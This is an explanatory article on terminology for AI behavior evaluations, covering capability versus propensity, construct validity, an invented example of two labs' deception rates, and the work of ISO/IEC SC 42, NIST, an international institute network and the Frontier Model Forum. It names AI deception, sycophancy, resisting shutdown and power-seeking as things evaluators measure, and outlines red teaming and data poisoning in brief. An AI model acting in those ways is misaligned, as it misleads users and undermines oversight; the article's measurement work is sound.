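# Shared terminology for AI behavior evaluations: the work of standards bodies, government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum

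## Why evaluators need shared words, and who is trying to supply them

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of an AI model, or of the larger system a company builds around it. Typically an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records the answers and scores them by a fixed rule. A task might be a multiple-choice question in chemistry, a program with a hidden flaw, or a conversation in which the user clearly wants approval for a bad plan. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and report the results in a system card, a published account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Government institutes and outside auditors run their own. Regulators and customers then compare the results, which works only if the terms mean the same thing in every report.

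People who evaluate AI systems often use the same words to mean different things. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, traced part of the problem to the mix of professions in the field. AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" differently. To an AI researcher, "validation" usually means checking a newly trained model on a validation dataset. In the glossary that Xia and Zhu propose for all three groups, it means confirming that a system meets its users' intended uses and expectations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks that an evaluator presents to a model, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

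### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as solving an equation or finding a flaw in a program. A propensity evaluation tests how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as admitting ignorance or making up an answer.

A model can have a capability and fail to show it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (displaying it). A low score may therefore come from a poorly written prompt, a refusal or a missing tool. Evaluators address this through capability elicitation, adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do at the level relevant to the test's purpose. The same adjustments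 can distort a propensity evaluation, because once an evaluator has pushed a model toward a behavior, the test no longer shows how often the model would behave that way on its own.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They began with item response theory, a method from psychological testing that predicts a test taker's chance of success on a single question. For a capability the standard formula is

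$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success sets in as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both hurt, so the researchers multiplied the curve by its mirror image:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

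Now θ is the strength of the tendency, the two values of b mark the lower and upper ends of the band in which the model is likely to succeed, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both do worse on average than a model that takes the even chance of $30. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities, which this scheme treats as tendencies a model cannot have too much of.

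A higher capability score means a more capable model, but a propensity score means little until the evaluator states which levels of the tendency are acceptable on the task being tested.

There is some evidence that measuring propensities as well as capabilities improves predictions, but it is narrow. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families toward one pole or the other of four tendencies, and they predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies and attributes the earlier gain to one of the original four, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of answering like an expert without the knowledge. The gain appeared on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage.

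Safety researchers worry about certain capabilities and certain propensities. Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone produce a pathogen, breaking into computer networks, or giving usable advice on chemical weapons. Alignment behaviors are tendencies that bear on whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and resisting shutdown. Romero and colleagues prefer the word "propensity" partly because they find it less loaded than "alignment", and their test battery covers risk aversion and extraversion as well as Machiavellianism. Most propensities in such a battery are harmless in most settings.

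A single score can also mix capability with propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably do poorly on persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the system cannot persuade people, when it tends not to try.

### Constructs, and whether a test measures them

Deception, like mathematical reasoning, is a construct, an abstract quality that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly, so they infer it from transcripts. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. A test of honesty that consisted of hard trivia questions and counted every wrong answer as a lie would have low construct validity. It would mostly measure knowledge, so a model that answered more questions correctly would score as more honest.

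The Network asks evaluators to write down a precise operational definition of the construct before they start, list what they have left out, and measure any sub-components separately. It also warns that automatic scoring pulls evaluators toward constructs that are easy for a machine to score and away from the one they care about. This warning is quite relevant to alignment behaviors, because a program has no answer key for whether a model meant to mislead, as it does for a multiple-choice question.

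Sometimes one word covers two constructs. The battery from Romero and colleagues includes both "power" as a value, the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends, and "need for power", the tendency to seek personal impact or control. They separate the two because research on human psychology does, and they concede that nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for AI. The term "power-seeking" in a system card could refer to either one if the card gave no further detail.

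### One set of transcripts, two deception rates

In an invented example, two laboratories receive the same 1,000 transcripts of conversations with the same model. In 20 of them the model states something it knows to be false. In another 60 it says nothing false but misleads the user by leaving out a fact. Laboratory A counts only the knowing falsehoods as deception, while Laboratory B also counts the misleading omissions.

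| | Transcripts | Laboratory A counts | Laboratory B counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehoods | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Misleading omissions | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reported deception rate | | 2% | 8% |

Laboratory B's figure is four times Laboratory A's, but none of the gap comes from the model's behavior. A larger sample of 100,000 transcripts would make both rates more precise without narrowing the gap.

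If the laboratories had tested different models, a reader with only the two headline rates could not tell which model was more honest or convert one rate to the other. Laboratory B's 80 transcripts could contain any number of knowing falsehoods from 0 to 80, so its model could score anywhere from 0% to 8% under Laboratory A's rule. Laboratory A never looked for omissions, so its model could score anywhere from 2% to 100% under Laboratory B's rule. If a regulator set a limit of 5% without saying what to count, a developer could pass or fail depending on which laboratory it chose.

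Publishing the two counts separately would fix most of this, because readers could then calculate either rate. But laboratories could still disagree about what "knowing" means. One might decide that a model knows a fact if it answers correctly when asked neutrally, while another might require the model's written reasoning to contain the true answer. These rules would select different transcripts, so the laboratories would no longer agree on the figure of 20.

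In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues offer a way to find where such a disagreement begins. They extend a three-step framework from political science, in which researchers turn a loose background concept into a systematized one, turn that into a procedure for annotators, and apply the procedure to particular cases. The invented laboratories disagree at the first step, over whether the concept includes omissions. The dispute about "knowing" arises at the second, where annotators need instructions. They also say that evaluators must take the contexts and metrics through the same steps. Two laboratories with identical scoring rules would still get different rates if one drew its transcripts from sales calls and the other from homework help, or if one divided by the number of transcripts and the other by the number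 of statements.

### Glossary, taxonomy and operational definition

People who call for "common terminology" may want a glossary, which defines words; a taxonomy, which divides a subject into kinds; or an operational definition, which specifies what a scorer counts. Xia and Zhu supply a glossary in a table and a taxonomy in a separate chart, which sorts evaluations by whether they examine a model or a whole system, and a narrow AI or a general one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts safety evaluations by method and by objective.

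The two invented laboratories could agree on a glossary that defined deception as "deliberately causing a false belief" and a taxonomy that split it into falsehood and omission, and they would still report 2% and 8%. To get comparable numbers, they would also need the operational definition, which specifies which kinds of deception count toward the total. The glossary would still prevent cruder confusions, such as calling an honest mistake a deception, and the taxonomy would identify the kinds to report separately.

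Even operational definitions of this kind leave some room for disagreement. Romero and colleagues use them as rubrics, each describing seven levels of a tendency, from -3 to +3, with worked examples. One language model wrote each test question and stored the range of levels at which a given answer is correct. To check the questions, another model read the rubric and the question and worked out the range itself. Across 8,374 questions, the two ranges matched exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Some of the mismatch may come from the design, since the stored ranges took only six forms and the second model could return others. Still, the result suggests that scorers using a detailed rubric reach similar but often not identical results, at least when both are language models.

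### The four bodies

**SC 42** is the subcommittee through which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. ISO dates the subcommittee's creation to 2017 and lists the OECD, the European Commission, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and the Partnership on AI among the organizations in liaison with it. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), also charges it with guiding other committees that develop AI applications. SC 42 issues consensus standards, which members approve through a formal vote. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, from the standards catalogue iTeh, describes ISO as an independent, non-governmental organization whose standards are voluntary. A company may ignore a standard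 unless a law or contract requires it.

**NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It writes guidance and invites public comment on drafts. Its draft AI 800-2, for example, is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems with automated benchmarks. NIST also convenes a consortium that brought together more than 280 organizations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. One of the consortium's task groups writes "zero drafts", which NIST offers to standards organizations as a starting point, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The guidance and the zero drafts are not binding. NIST also houses CAISI, the centre that tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST directs the centre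 toward "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a NIST page that uses the centre's newest name.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (**the Network**) is a group of governments that work together through their AI institutes and similar offices. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dates from November 2024, and the United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by UK AISI, the British institute. Members publish joint statements and run joint tests. Their fullest document is the *Best Practice* of July 2026. In *Best practice for automated evaluation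 of large language models* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents it as help for third-party evaluators and for organizations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. The document is advice that no standards organization has voted on, and it has no legal force.

**The Frontier Model Forum** is an industry non-profit. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and requires any new member to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board of one executive from each of the six. The Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on public consultations. None of these is formally binding, even on members. But the members build the models and write the system cards, so a term they agree on can enter practice without a vote.

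### Four questions for every document

These documents differ so much in origin and authority that they need a common test. For that test, this reference uses four questions of its own, listed below, which none of the four bodies has adopted.

1. Does the document name the behavior?
2. Does it define the behavior?
3. Does it explain how to measure it?
4. Do developers use the term?

A list of risks that includes "deception" without defining it may be enough to make developers look for deception, but each will look for something different. A definition narrows the search only if it is specific enough to exclude something. "Behavior that misleads", for example, is too broad because it includes honest mistakes.

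The two invented laboratories differ on the question about measurement. To pass it, a document has to specify whether omissions count, what evidence shows that the model knew the truth, and which denominator to use. General advice to define the construct precisely is sound, but it leaves these decisions to the evaluator, so two careful evaluators can follow it and still arrive at 2% and 8%.

Readers can find out whether developers use a standard's terms by checking system cards and other developers' reports. A well-defined term may go unused, while a word that no standard defines may appear in every system card. Shared wording is also weak evidence of agreement, since two laboratories can both write "deception" and mean different things by it.

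## What the voted ISO/IEC standards define

SC 42's general vocabulary is in ISO/IEC 22989, and its guidance on testing is in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Together they formally define the parts of an AI system and the steps of a test. The free previews that ISO and IEC publish contain no definitions of deception, sycophancy or resistance to shutdown. "AI alignment" appears only in the explanatory text of an amendment that was still a draft in June 2026.

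### How a definition gets through SC 42

A new standard begins as a proposal, which SC 42 puts to a ballot. In April 2022, for example, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a document about verifying and validating AI systems, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. If the project goes ahead, a working group writes the text. Working Group 1 handles the foundational standards, including the vocabulary, and a joint group with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, handles testing. NIST intends its zero drafts as starting texts for this early stage.

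The working group's text then circulates as a committee draft. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text goes to ISO's Central Secretariat, and national standards bodies vote on it as a Draft International Standard. At least 75% of the bodies that vote must approve it, and the final draft must reach the same threshold in a confirmation vote, according to ISO (2026). If 40 bodies voted, 30 approvals would be enough, even if the other ten all objected to the same definition. That threshold applies to International Standards such as ISO/IEC 22989. ISO has different criteria for other types of document, including the Technical Specifications that make up the testing series.

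Countries' standards organizations vote on the standards, so an AI company has no vote of its own. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) counts 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts across all the work of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. Drafts attract enough comments that SC 42 set up an ad hoc group in late 2022 on the logistics of resolving them.

ISO gives every project a numerical stage code. The examples below come from ISO's list of SC 42 projects as of June 2026.

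| Stage | Type of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | Approved work item or working draft | Red teaming (42119-7), at 20.00 |
| 30 | Committee draft | Risks in generative AI systems (25568), at 30.20 |
| 40 | Draft International Standard | AI system methods and capabilities (42102), at 40.20 |
| 50 | Final draft | Human oversight of AI systems (42105), at 50.00 |
| 60 | Standard in or after publication | AI concepts and terminology (22989), at 60.60 |

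Definitions must follow the editorial rules in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives. Each entry has a number, a term, any accepted synonyms and a definition written as a single phrase with no opening article. Notes or examples may follow. When a definition contains another defined term, the entry gives that term's number so that readers can look it up and replace the term with its definition.

This form works well for a glossary, but it leaves little room for measurement. The entry for "concept drift", for instance, describes a change over time in the statistical properties of a model's input data that makes the model perform worse, but it doesn't specify how much worse. An entry for deception could state whether misleading omissions count, but instructions for scoring a transcript would have to go into a testing standard.

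### The 2022 vocabulary

ISO/IEC (2022) published ISO/IEC 22989 on 19 July 2022, for use by companies, government agencies and non-profits and as a base for other standards. In April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make it freely available. Many of its definitions also appear in a later document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which defines 46 terms and takes 27 of them from the 2022 vocabulary. Several of the 27 bear on evaluation or behavior:

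- An "AI system" is an engineered system that generates outputs such as content or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".
- "Explainability" is the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results "in a way that humans can understand".
- "Machine learning" is a process of optimizing a model's parameters so that its "behaviour reflects the data or experience".
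- "Test data" is "data used to assess the performance of a final model".
- "Knowledge" is abstracted information about objects, events, concepts or rules, organized for systematic use toward a goal.

A note under "knowledge" adds that the word does not imply understanding when applied to AI. That is a sensible precaution in a vocabulary that also covers older rule-based systems, but it does not settle the two invented laboratories' disagreement about whether a model "knew" its statement was false. Under this definition, a model's knowledge is stored information, so a laboratory would still need a rule for deciding whether the model had used that information when it gave the false answer.

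The same 46 entries do resolve the confusion over "validation" that Xia and Zhu described. "Validation" alone means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. "Validation data" keeps its machine-learning sense of data for comparing candidate models. Engineers and AI researchers who followed the document could each keep their usual meaning without misreading the other.

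The document also has no entry for "benchmark", "capability", "red teaming" or "behaviour". It defines "testing" as activities that help with the "discovery or evaluation of properties of one or more test items", but it doesn't define "evaluation". People who test language models would find its testing terms less familiar than its AI terms. The seven terms for kinds and stages of testing come from an existing software-testing standard, and "verification" and "validation" come from a software-quality standard.

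Bias is the defined term closest to a tendency that an evaluator could measure. The document defines it, in a phrase from an earlier SC 42 report, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others". This excludes one-off errors and covers any kind of treatment, from perception to decision. The evaluator still has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference counts.

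None of the 27 borrowed definitions covers an alignment behavior such as deception. But the numbering in the 2022 vocabulary they come from runs to at least 102 entries, so the standard may define deception elsewhere.

### Amendment 1 and the arrival of "AI alignment"

Amendment 1 adds terms for generative AI. ISO/IEC registered the project on 27 October 2023, and the European work item followed in May 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a project page from the German standards body. National bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the amendment at stage 40.60, which means that voting has closed but does not indicate the result. A catalogue entry for the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives 17 March 2027 as the projected publication date of the European version.

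The draft adds 17 numbered entries, including "foundation model", "large language model", "token" and "prompt". Most of the others are terms for model architectures or training methods. "Transformer", the design behind most language models, has two entries, one for the underlying algorithm and one for a network that combines an encoder and a decoder. None of the new entries is in the part of the vocabulary that contains "explainability".

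The draft adds a passage on alignment to an existing explanatory clause. In it, ISO/IEC describe AI alignment as the effort to ensure that a system's use and outcomes agree with "the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". They describe safety alignment as the subset of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

The passage describes alignment as something people do to a system. A developer could work hard at it and still release a model that lies to its users, and the passage has no term for this behavior. It also does not specify whose expectations count when people disagree, as when a user wants praise for a bad business plan and the user's investors would prefer the truth. Because "alignment" has no numbered entry, a later standard cannot import its definition the way the testing document imports "AI system". Judged by the four questions from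 the previous section, the draft names alignment as a general aim but does not name, define or measure any particular alignment behavior.

The draft treats hallucination somewhat similarly. A catalogue summary of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), lists hallucination as a topic and describes it as a tendency to produce content without direct grounding in source data. The draft's explanatory text mentions that retrieving relevant documents can reduce hallucinations. However, "hallucination" is not one of the 17 new entries, even though it is a familiar fault of language models and a proposed SC 42 testing standard lists it as a risk.

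Even basic terms are difficult to keep consistent within one subcommittee. The draft amendment defines an "AI model" as a "model used in an AI system". The testing document, which ISO and IEC published in November 2025 while national bodies were still voting on the amendment, defines it as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". The two definitions will usually cover the same things, but a newly trained model not yet built into a system meets the testing document's definition and not a literal reading of the amendment's. Developers run many of their evaluations on models at about that stage.

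Amendment 2 is at an earlier stage than Amendment 1 and stood at stage 20.00 in June 2026. DIN places it in Working Group 1 and gives its starting date as 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting closed on Amendment 1. Its title is just "Amendment 2", so it is unclear whether it deals with alignment behaviors. The other new vocabulary projects on ISO's list are more specific. One covers AI terms in healthcare, and another covers the engineering of AI systems for particular domains.

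### The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing

SC 42 discussed working with SC 7 on testing AI systems as early as April 2021. ISO/IEC had already published a report on testing AI-based systems, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020). By June 2026, the new series had one published part and three in preparation.

| Part | Subject | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
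| 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second draft, stage 50.00 |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved work item, stage 20.00 |
| 42119-8 | Quality assessment of text-to-text systems that use generative AI | Approved work item, stage 20.00 |

**Part 3** covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the project to 10 November 2022. An undated page from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) lists Part 3 as under publication, with an October 2025 edition date and up to seven weeks of production work left. However, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* reports that a second draft reached stage 50.00 on 6 February 2026.

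**Part 7** will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. According to its scope, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will include definitions specific to red teaming in AI and methods for planning an exercise and reporting the findings. It would be the first SC 42 document with the declared purpose of defining red teaming. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025.

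**Part 8** covers chatbots and other systems that take text prompts and return text. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the British standards body BSI's page on the proposal, describes methods of quality assessment as "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them". It also reports growing demand for standard approaches from industry, including model developers, but names no company. DIN dates the project to 12 September 2025.

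Part 7 could end up using "red teaming" more broadly than Part 8. The Part 7 scope includes attack vectors of any kind, while the Part 8 proposal limits the term to attacks made through prompts. This excludes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data before training. The proposers chose this limit because, they say, governments and companies mostly carry out red teaming through prompts. They also plan to build on Part 7, so the two groups have a chance to reconcile their usage. If they don't, a developer could report a "red teaming assessment" under Part 8 without having tried an attack that a reader of Part 7 would expect.

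The Part 8 proposal distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking more clearly. Red teamers improvise to find weaknesses, while benchmarking needs a target or scoring criteria set in advance. The proposal treats the two as complementary and notes that the AI institutes use both.

One stated aim of Part 8 is to make results comparable. The proposal also says that the standard will not directly set quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts, which makes that aim harder to meet. A shared list of concerns would help readers check whether two developers had looked for the same faults, but it would not make their failure rates comparable if one counted conversations and the other counted replies.

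### Behavior as a requirement the user sets

The published Part 2 lists named test types but not named behaviors. Each test type focuses on a particular quality characteristic, and evaluators can take checklists of these characteristics from two other standards, ISO/IEC 25010 and ISO/IEC 25059. ISO/IEC sell the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends partway through the common test types, which include functional, accessibility and compatibility testing. The table of contents lists further sections on data quality and on tests specific to AI models.

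Everything else depends on the risks that the user identifies. Suppose a bank wants to test an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts. Under the method in ISO/IEC's document, its testers would work roughly as follows:

1. They identify a risk, for example that the assistant misleads customers about fees.
2. They estimate how likely this is and how much harm it would do, and combine the two into a level of exposure.
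3. They rank it against other risks and decide whether testing is a suitable response at all.
4. They choose where to test (the model alone or the whole system), what type of test to run and how to design the cases.
5. They record the plan and the results in the format of an existing software-testing standard.

The method can therefore cover deception without naming it. It also distinguishes validation from verification, which confirms only that a system fulfills its specified requirements. If the bank's specification prohibited only false statements about fees, an assistant that never mentioned a monthly charge could pass verification. It could still fail validation, because customers need to know about the charge to choose an account.

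But another bank could follow the same five steps with a requirement that covered omissions from the start, and the two banks would report different rates for an identical assistant. The method standardizes how testers get from a risk to a documented result, but leaves each bank to decide what counts as misleading. A named list with operational definitions would make the two banks' figures comparable, but it would also impose the same definition on a bank, a hospital and a game studio. A document meant for every kind of AI system probably has to leave some choices to the user, but this makes it less suitable for comparing general-purpose models that do much the same job for everyone.

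Part 8 might move closer to a named list, since its proposal mentions hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. The proposal omits sycophancy, deliberate deception and resistance to shutdown, but it presents its risks as examples, so the working group could add them.

Some other SC 42 projects have titles that come closer to alignment behaviors. According to ISO, by June 2026 the subcommittee had published a standard on the controllability of automated AI systems and had a draft on "AI-enhanced nudging". The first could be relevant to shutdown and the second to manipulation, but the titles do not show whether either document defines what a model does when it resists control or manipulates a user.

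### What a vote can establish

ISO publishes an International Standard only if at least three quarters of the national bodies that vote accept its text, so a published standard is stronger evidence of agreement than a company's glossary or a single agency's draft. The votes may also matter to companies that took no part in them. According to the cover page of Amendment 1, national regulations may come to refer to drafts of this kind once they become standards.

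The 75% figure applies to the text as a whole, so a national body might vote for the generative AI amendment because it wants a definition of "foundation model" and care little about the sentence on alignment. The vote also doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google or anyone else uses the definitions in its reports.

SC 42 is trying to define "red teaming", a term that AI developers have used for years, each with their own idea of what it includes. In its proposal for Part 8, BSI justifies including red teaming partly on the ground that developers already cite it in their system cards. Developers will be free to keep using their own definitions after Parts 7 and 8 come out.

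## What NIST's public drafts propose, and how commenters replied

NIST publishes its AI guidance in draft, takes comments by email from anyone, and decides what to change without a vote. In 2023 it issued a glossary of trustworthy-AI terms, NIST AI 100-3. Its later drafts deal more directly with evaluation. They include a 2025 outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks (January 2026), and NIST AI 200-2 on customized assessments (August 2026). NIST asked for help with terminology each time.

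### Evaluation as the umbrella term

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) is the plan for a text that NIST intends to offer to SC 42. It arranges its four main terms in a hierarchy, with evaluation as the broadest. Verification and validation are kinds of evaluation with particular goals, and testing is one of many evaluation methods.

| Term | NIST's working definition, in brief | ISO source | Example |
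|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, by a clear and documented method | None given | A company compares software vendors |
| Verification | Ensuring that the output of design and development meets the specifications | ISO 9000 | A supplier checks a system against the client's specifications |
| Validation | Ensuring that the product meets the requirements of its intended use | ISO 9000 | A buyer checks that a system meets its business needs |
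| Testing | Strictly specified determination of measurable characteristics, by a repeatable procedure | Based on the ISO 17000 family | An evaluator counts how many inputs from a dataset a system answers correctly |

ISO 9000 is ISO's vocabulary for quality management, and the ISO 17000 family covers conformity assessment. NIST does not name a source for "evaluation", a term that ISO/IEC's published document on testing AI does not define.

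NIST uses "evaluation" for the whole activity of judging something against criteria. The Network, in which NIST's CAISI takes part, uses the word for a set of tasks. Running that set would be only one test within an evaluation in NIST's sense. NIST uses "testing" more narrowly than SC 42, which counts any activity that helps someone discover or evaluate a property of the thing being tested. A red teamer who improvises attacks on a chatbot would be testing it in SC 42's sense, but perhaps only evaluating it in NIST's.

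Under NIST's definitions, the two hypothetical laboratories' work would qualify as a test only if each had first written down what it counts as deception. NIST does not choose between their rules, so their deception rates would still differ. But it does want reports to show how evaluators defined and measured each characteristic, so a reader would see that Laboratory A did not count misleading omissions.

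NIST also plans to define "validity" and "reliability" as properties of an evaluation method, but elsewhere it uses both words for properties of an AI system. NIST's report on the ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation (2025) defines validity as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliable test can show that a chatbot is unreliable in this sense, so an evaluator who reports on "reliability" has to specify whether it is the test's or the system's.

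### What NIST leaves to the evaluator

NIST's text will offer a framework for setting objectives, turning them into requirements and choosing methods that meet them. NIST does not plan to recommend particular methods, because it considers the field to be "developing too rapidly" for a specific or technical standard. Appendices will contain worked examples and a catalogue of current methods, though NIST expects the catalogue to be incomplete.

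NIST says that an organization may be unable to turn a requirement into testable criteria, and that TEVV methods may never fully address some heavily debated issues, including some "related to ethical behavior". It still sees value in working with an abstract concept in such cases, as when a company surveys users about their satisfaction instead of breaking satisfaction down into metrics. This approach is somewhat less precise and reliable, but an evaluator who narrows the concept learns less about the system. Laboratory A's rule may be easier to apply consistently than Laboratory B's, but it misses 60 of the 80 transcripts in which the model misled a user.

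### The disputed uses of "red teaming"

NIST singles out the term "red teaming", writing that some common uses of it in AI conflict both with other uses in AI and with usage in other fields. NIST promises to avoid such inconsistencies but does not list them or define the term. It accepts "test data" because readers can easily tell the machine-learning sense from the activity of testing.

NIST's own documents use "red teaming" in more than one way. In the ARIA pilot, it means that human testers use adversarial prompts or stress tests to check whether an application stays within its guardrails. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* uses the term for security competitions in which participants develop new attacks on models and their defenses. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives that commented on the outline, treats red teaming as one part of adversarial evaluation. In its longest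 example of adversarial evaluation, a simulated environment, rather than a human attacker, learns how to defeat an autonomous system while the system learns to cope.

The ARIA version also defines success unusually. Each guardrail specifies what an application must withhold and what it may share, and the application violates the guardrail if it gets either wrong. In one scenario, testers succeeded if they made a chatbot either reveal the endings of television series or withhold harmless information about the same shows. A conventional security exercise would usually count a refusal to answer as resisting the attack. A success rate from ARIA therefore mixes leaks with excessive caution unless the report separates them.

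Even with guardrails this specific, annotators were often unsure whether the application had violated one. They reached that question in 741 of the annotations that NIST labels non-calibrated, answering yes in 185 cases and no in 445. In the other 111 (15%), they could not decide. A rule against spoilers is much easier to write than a rule against deception, so people scoring deception will probably be unsure at least as often.

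TechNet asks NIST to move adversarial evaluation out of the appendix, define it, and make it a core step for high-risk systems. It also asks for a definition of "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together and the defenders improve their protections in real time. Purple teaming results mean something different from red teaming results. If the defenders fix weaknesses during the exercise, the share of successful attacks should fall over time, so an overall average would not describe the system at the start or at the end.

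### Criteria that nobody can list in advance

NIST defines an evaluation as measuring something against a set of criteria, so somebody has to choose the criteria first. Several commenters pointed out that this is hard with general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts these models with a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The classifier takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output, and its developers understand the risks well. A general-purpose model is far less constrained, and its developers may not know which capabilities and risks to test for. The Forum therefore asks NIST for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI.

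Hugging Face (2025), a platform for sharing models and datasets, objects to the hierarchy itself. It considers TEVV one approach to evaluation among several, alongside benchmarking, real-world impact studies and exploratory work that looks for unexpected behaviors. Some of this disagreement is about labels, since NIST already treats benchmarking as a method within TEVV. Exploratory work is harder to fit within TEVV, because someone looking for surprises has no criteria to measure against. TechNet similarly asks NIST to separate assurance, which confirms that a system meets its requirements, from "adversarial discovery", which finds unknown flaws.

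The definition has a weakness when applied to alignment behaviors. A developer may discover that a model flatters its users only by reading conversations collected for some other purpose. If the outline is taken literally, this work becomes an evaluation only when someone writes down what counts as flattery and checks the conversations again.

The Forum also wants NIST to define "model" and "system", which the outline uses without explanation. Companies usually add safeguards to a model before they release it as part of a system, so the two can behave differently and need different tests. A model tested without those safeguards could therefore have a very different deception rate from the system customers use.

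The Forum also wants NIST to explain "marginal risk", the additional risk a system creates compared with the tools people already have. Suppose 20 of 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 26 of 100 can with a search engine and a model. The model adds 6 percentage points, but a report that gave only the 26% would make it look much more dangerous. The comparison works well for misuse, such as the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats the Forum gives as examples. It works less well for deception because a search engine has no tendency to deceive that could serve as the baseline, though an evaluator could compare one model's deception rate with another's.

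### Flexibility, and a request for fixed metrics

The industry associations like that the outline is not prescriptive. TechNet praises NIST for a framework that does not mandate methods, and asks for room to adapt as AI systems change. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, agrees and describes voluntary standards as a source of flexibility. The two letters are probably best read as one position, because they carry the same date and all eight of the Chamber's recommendations also appear in TechNet's letter, with the same two security frameworks as examples.

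But TechNet also asks for a library of "mathematically defined metrics" for different risks, which is a quite rigid approach. It argues that calling a model "robust" or "fair" is not enough without a standard way to quantify those properties. Organizations would choose metrics from the library according to their needs. The library could include one metric for knowing falsehoods and another for falsehoods plus misleading omissions. Developers could still choose different metrics, and some would presumably choose the one that makes their models look better, but each name would refer to a single rule. That would remove much of the confusion between the two invented laboratories without forcing either to change what it measures.

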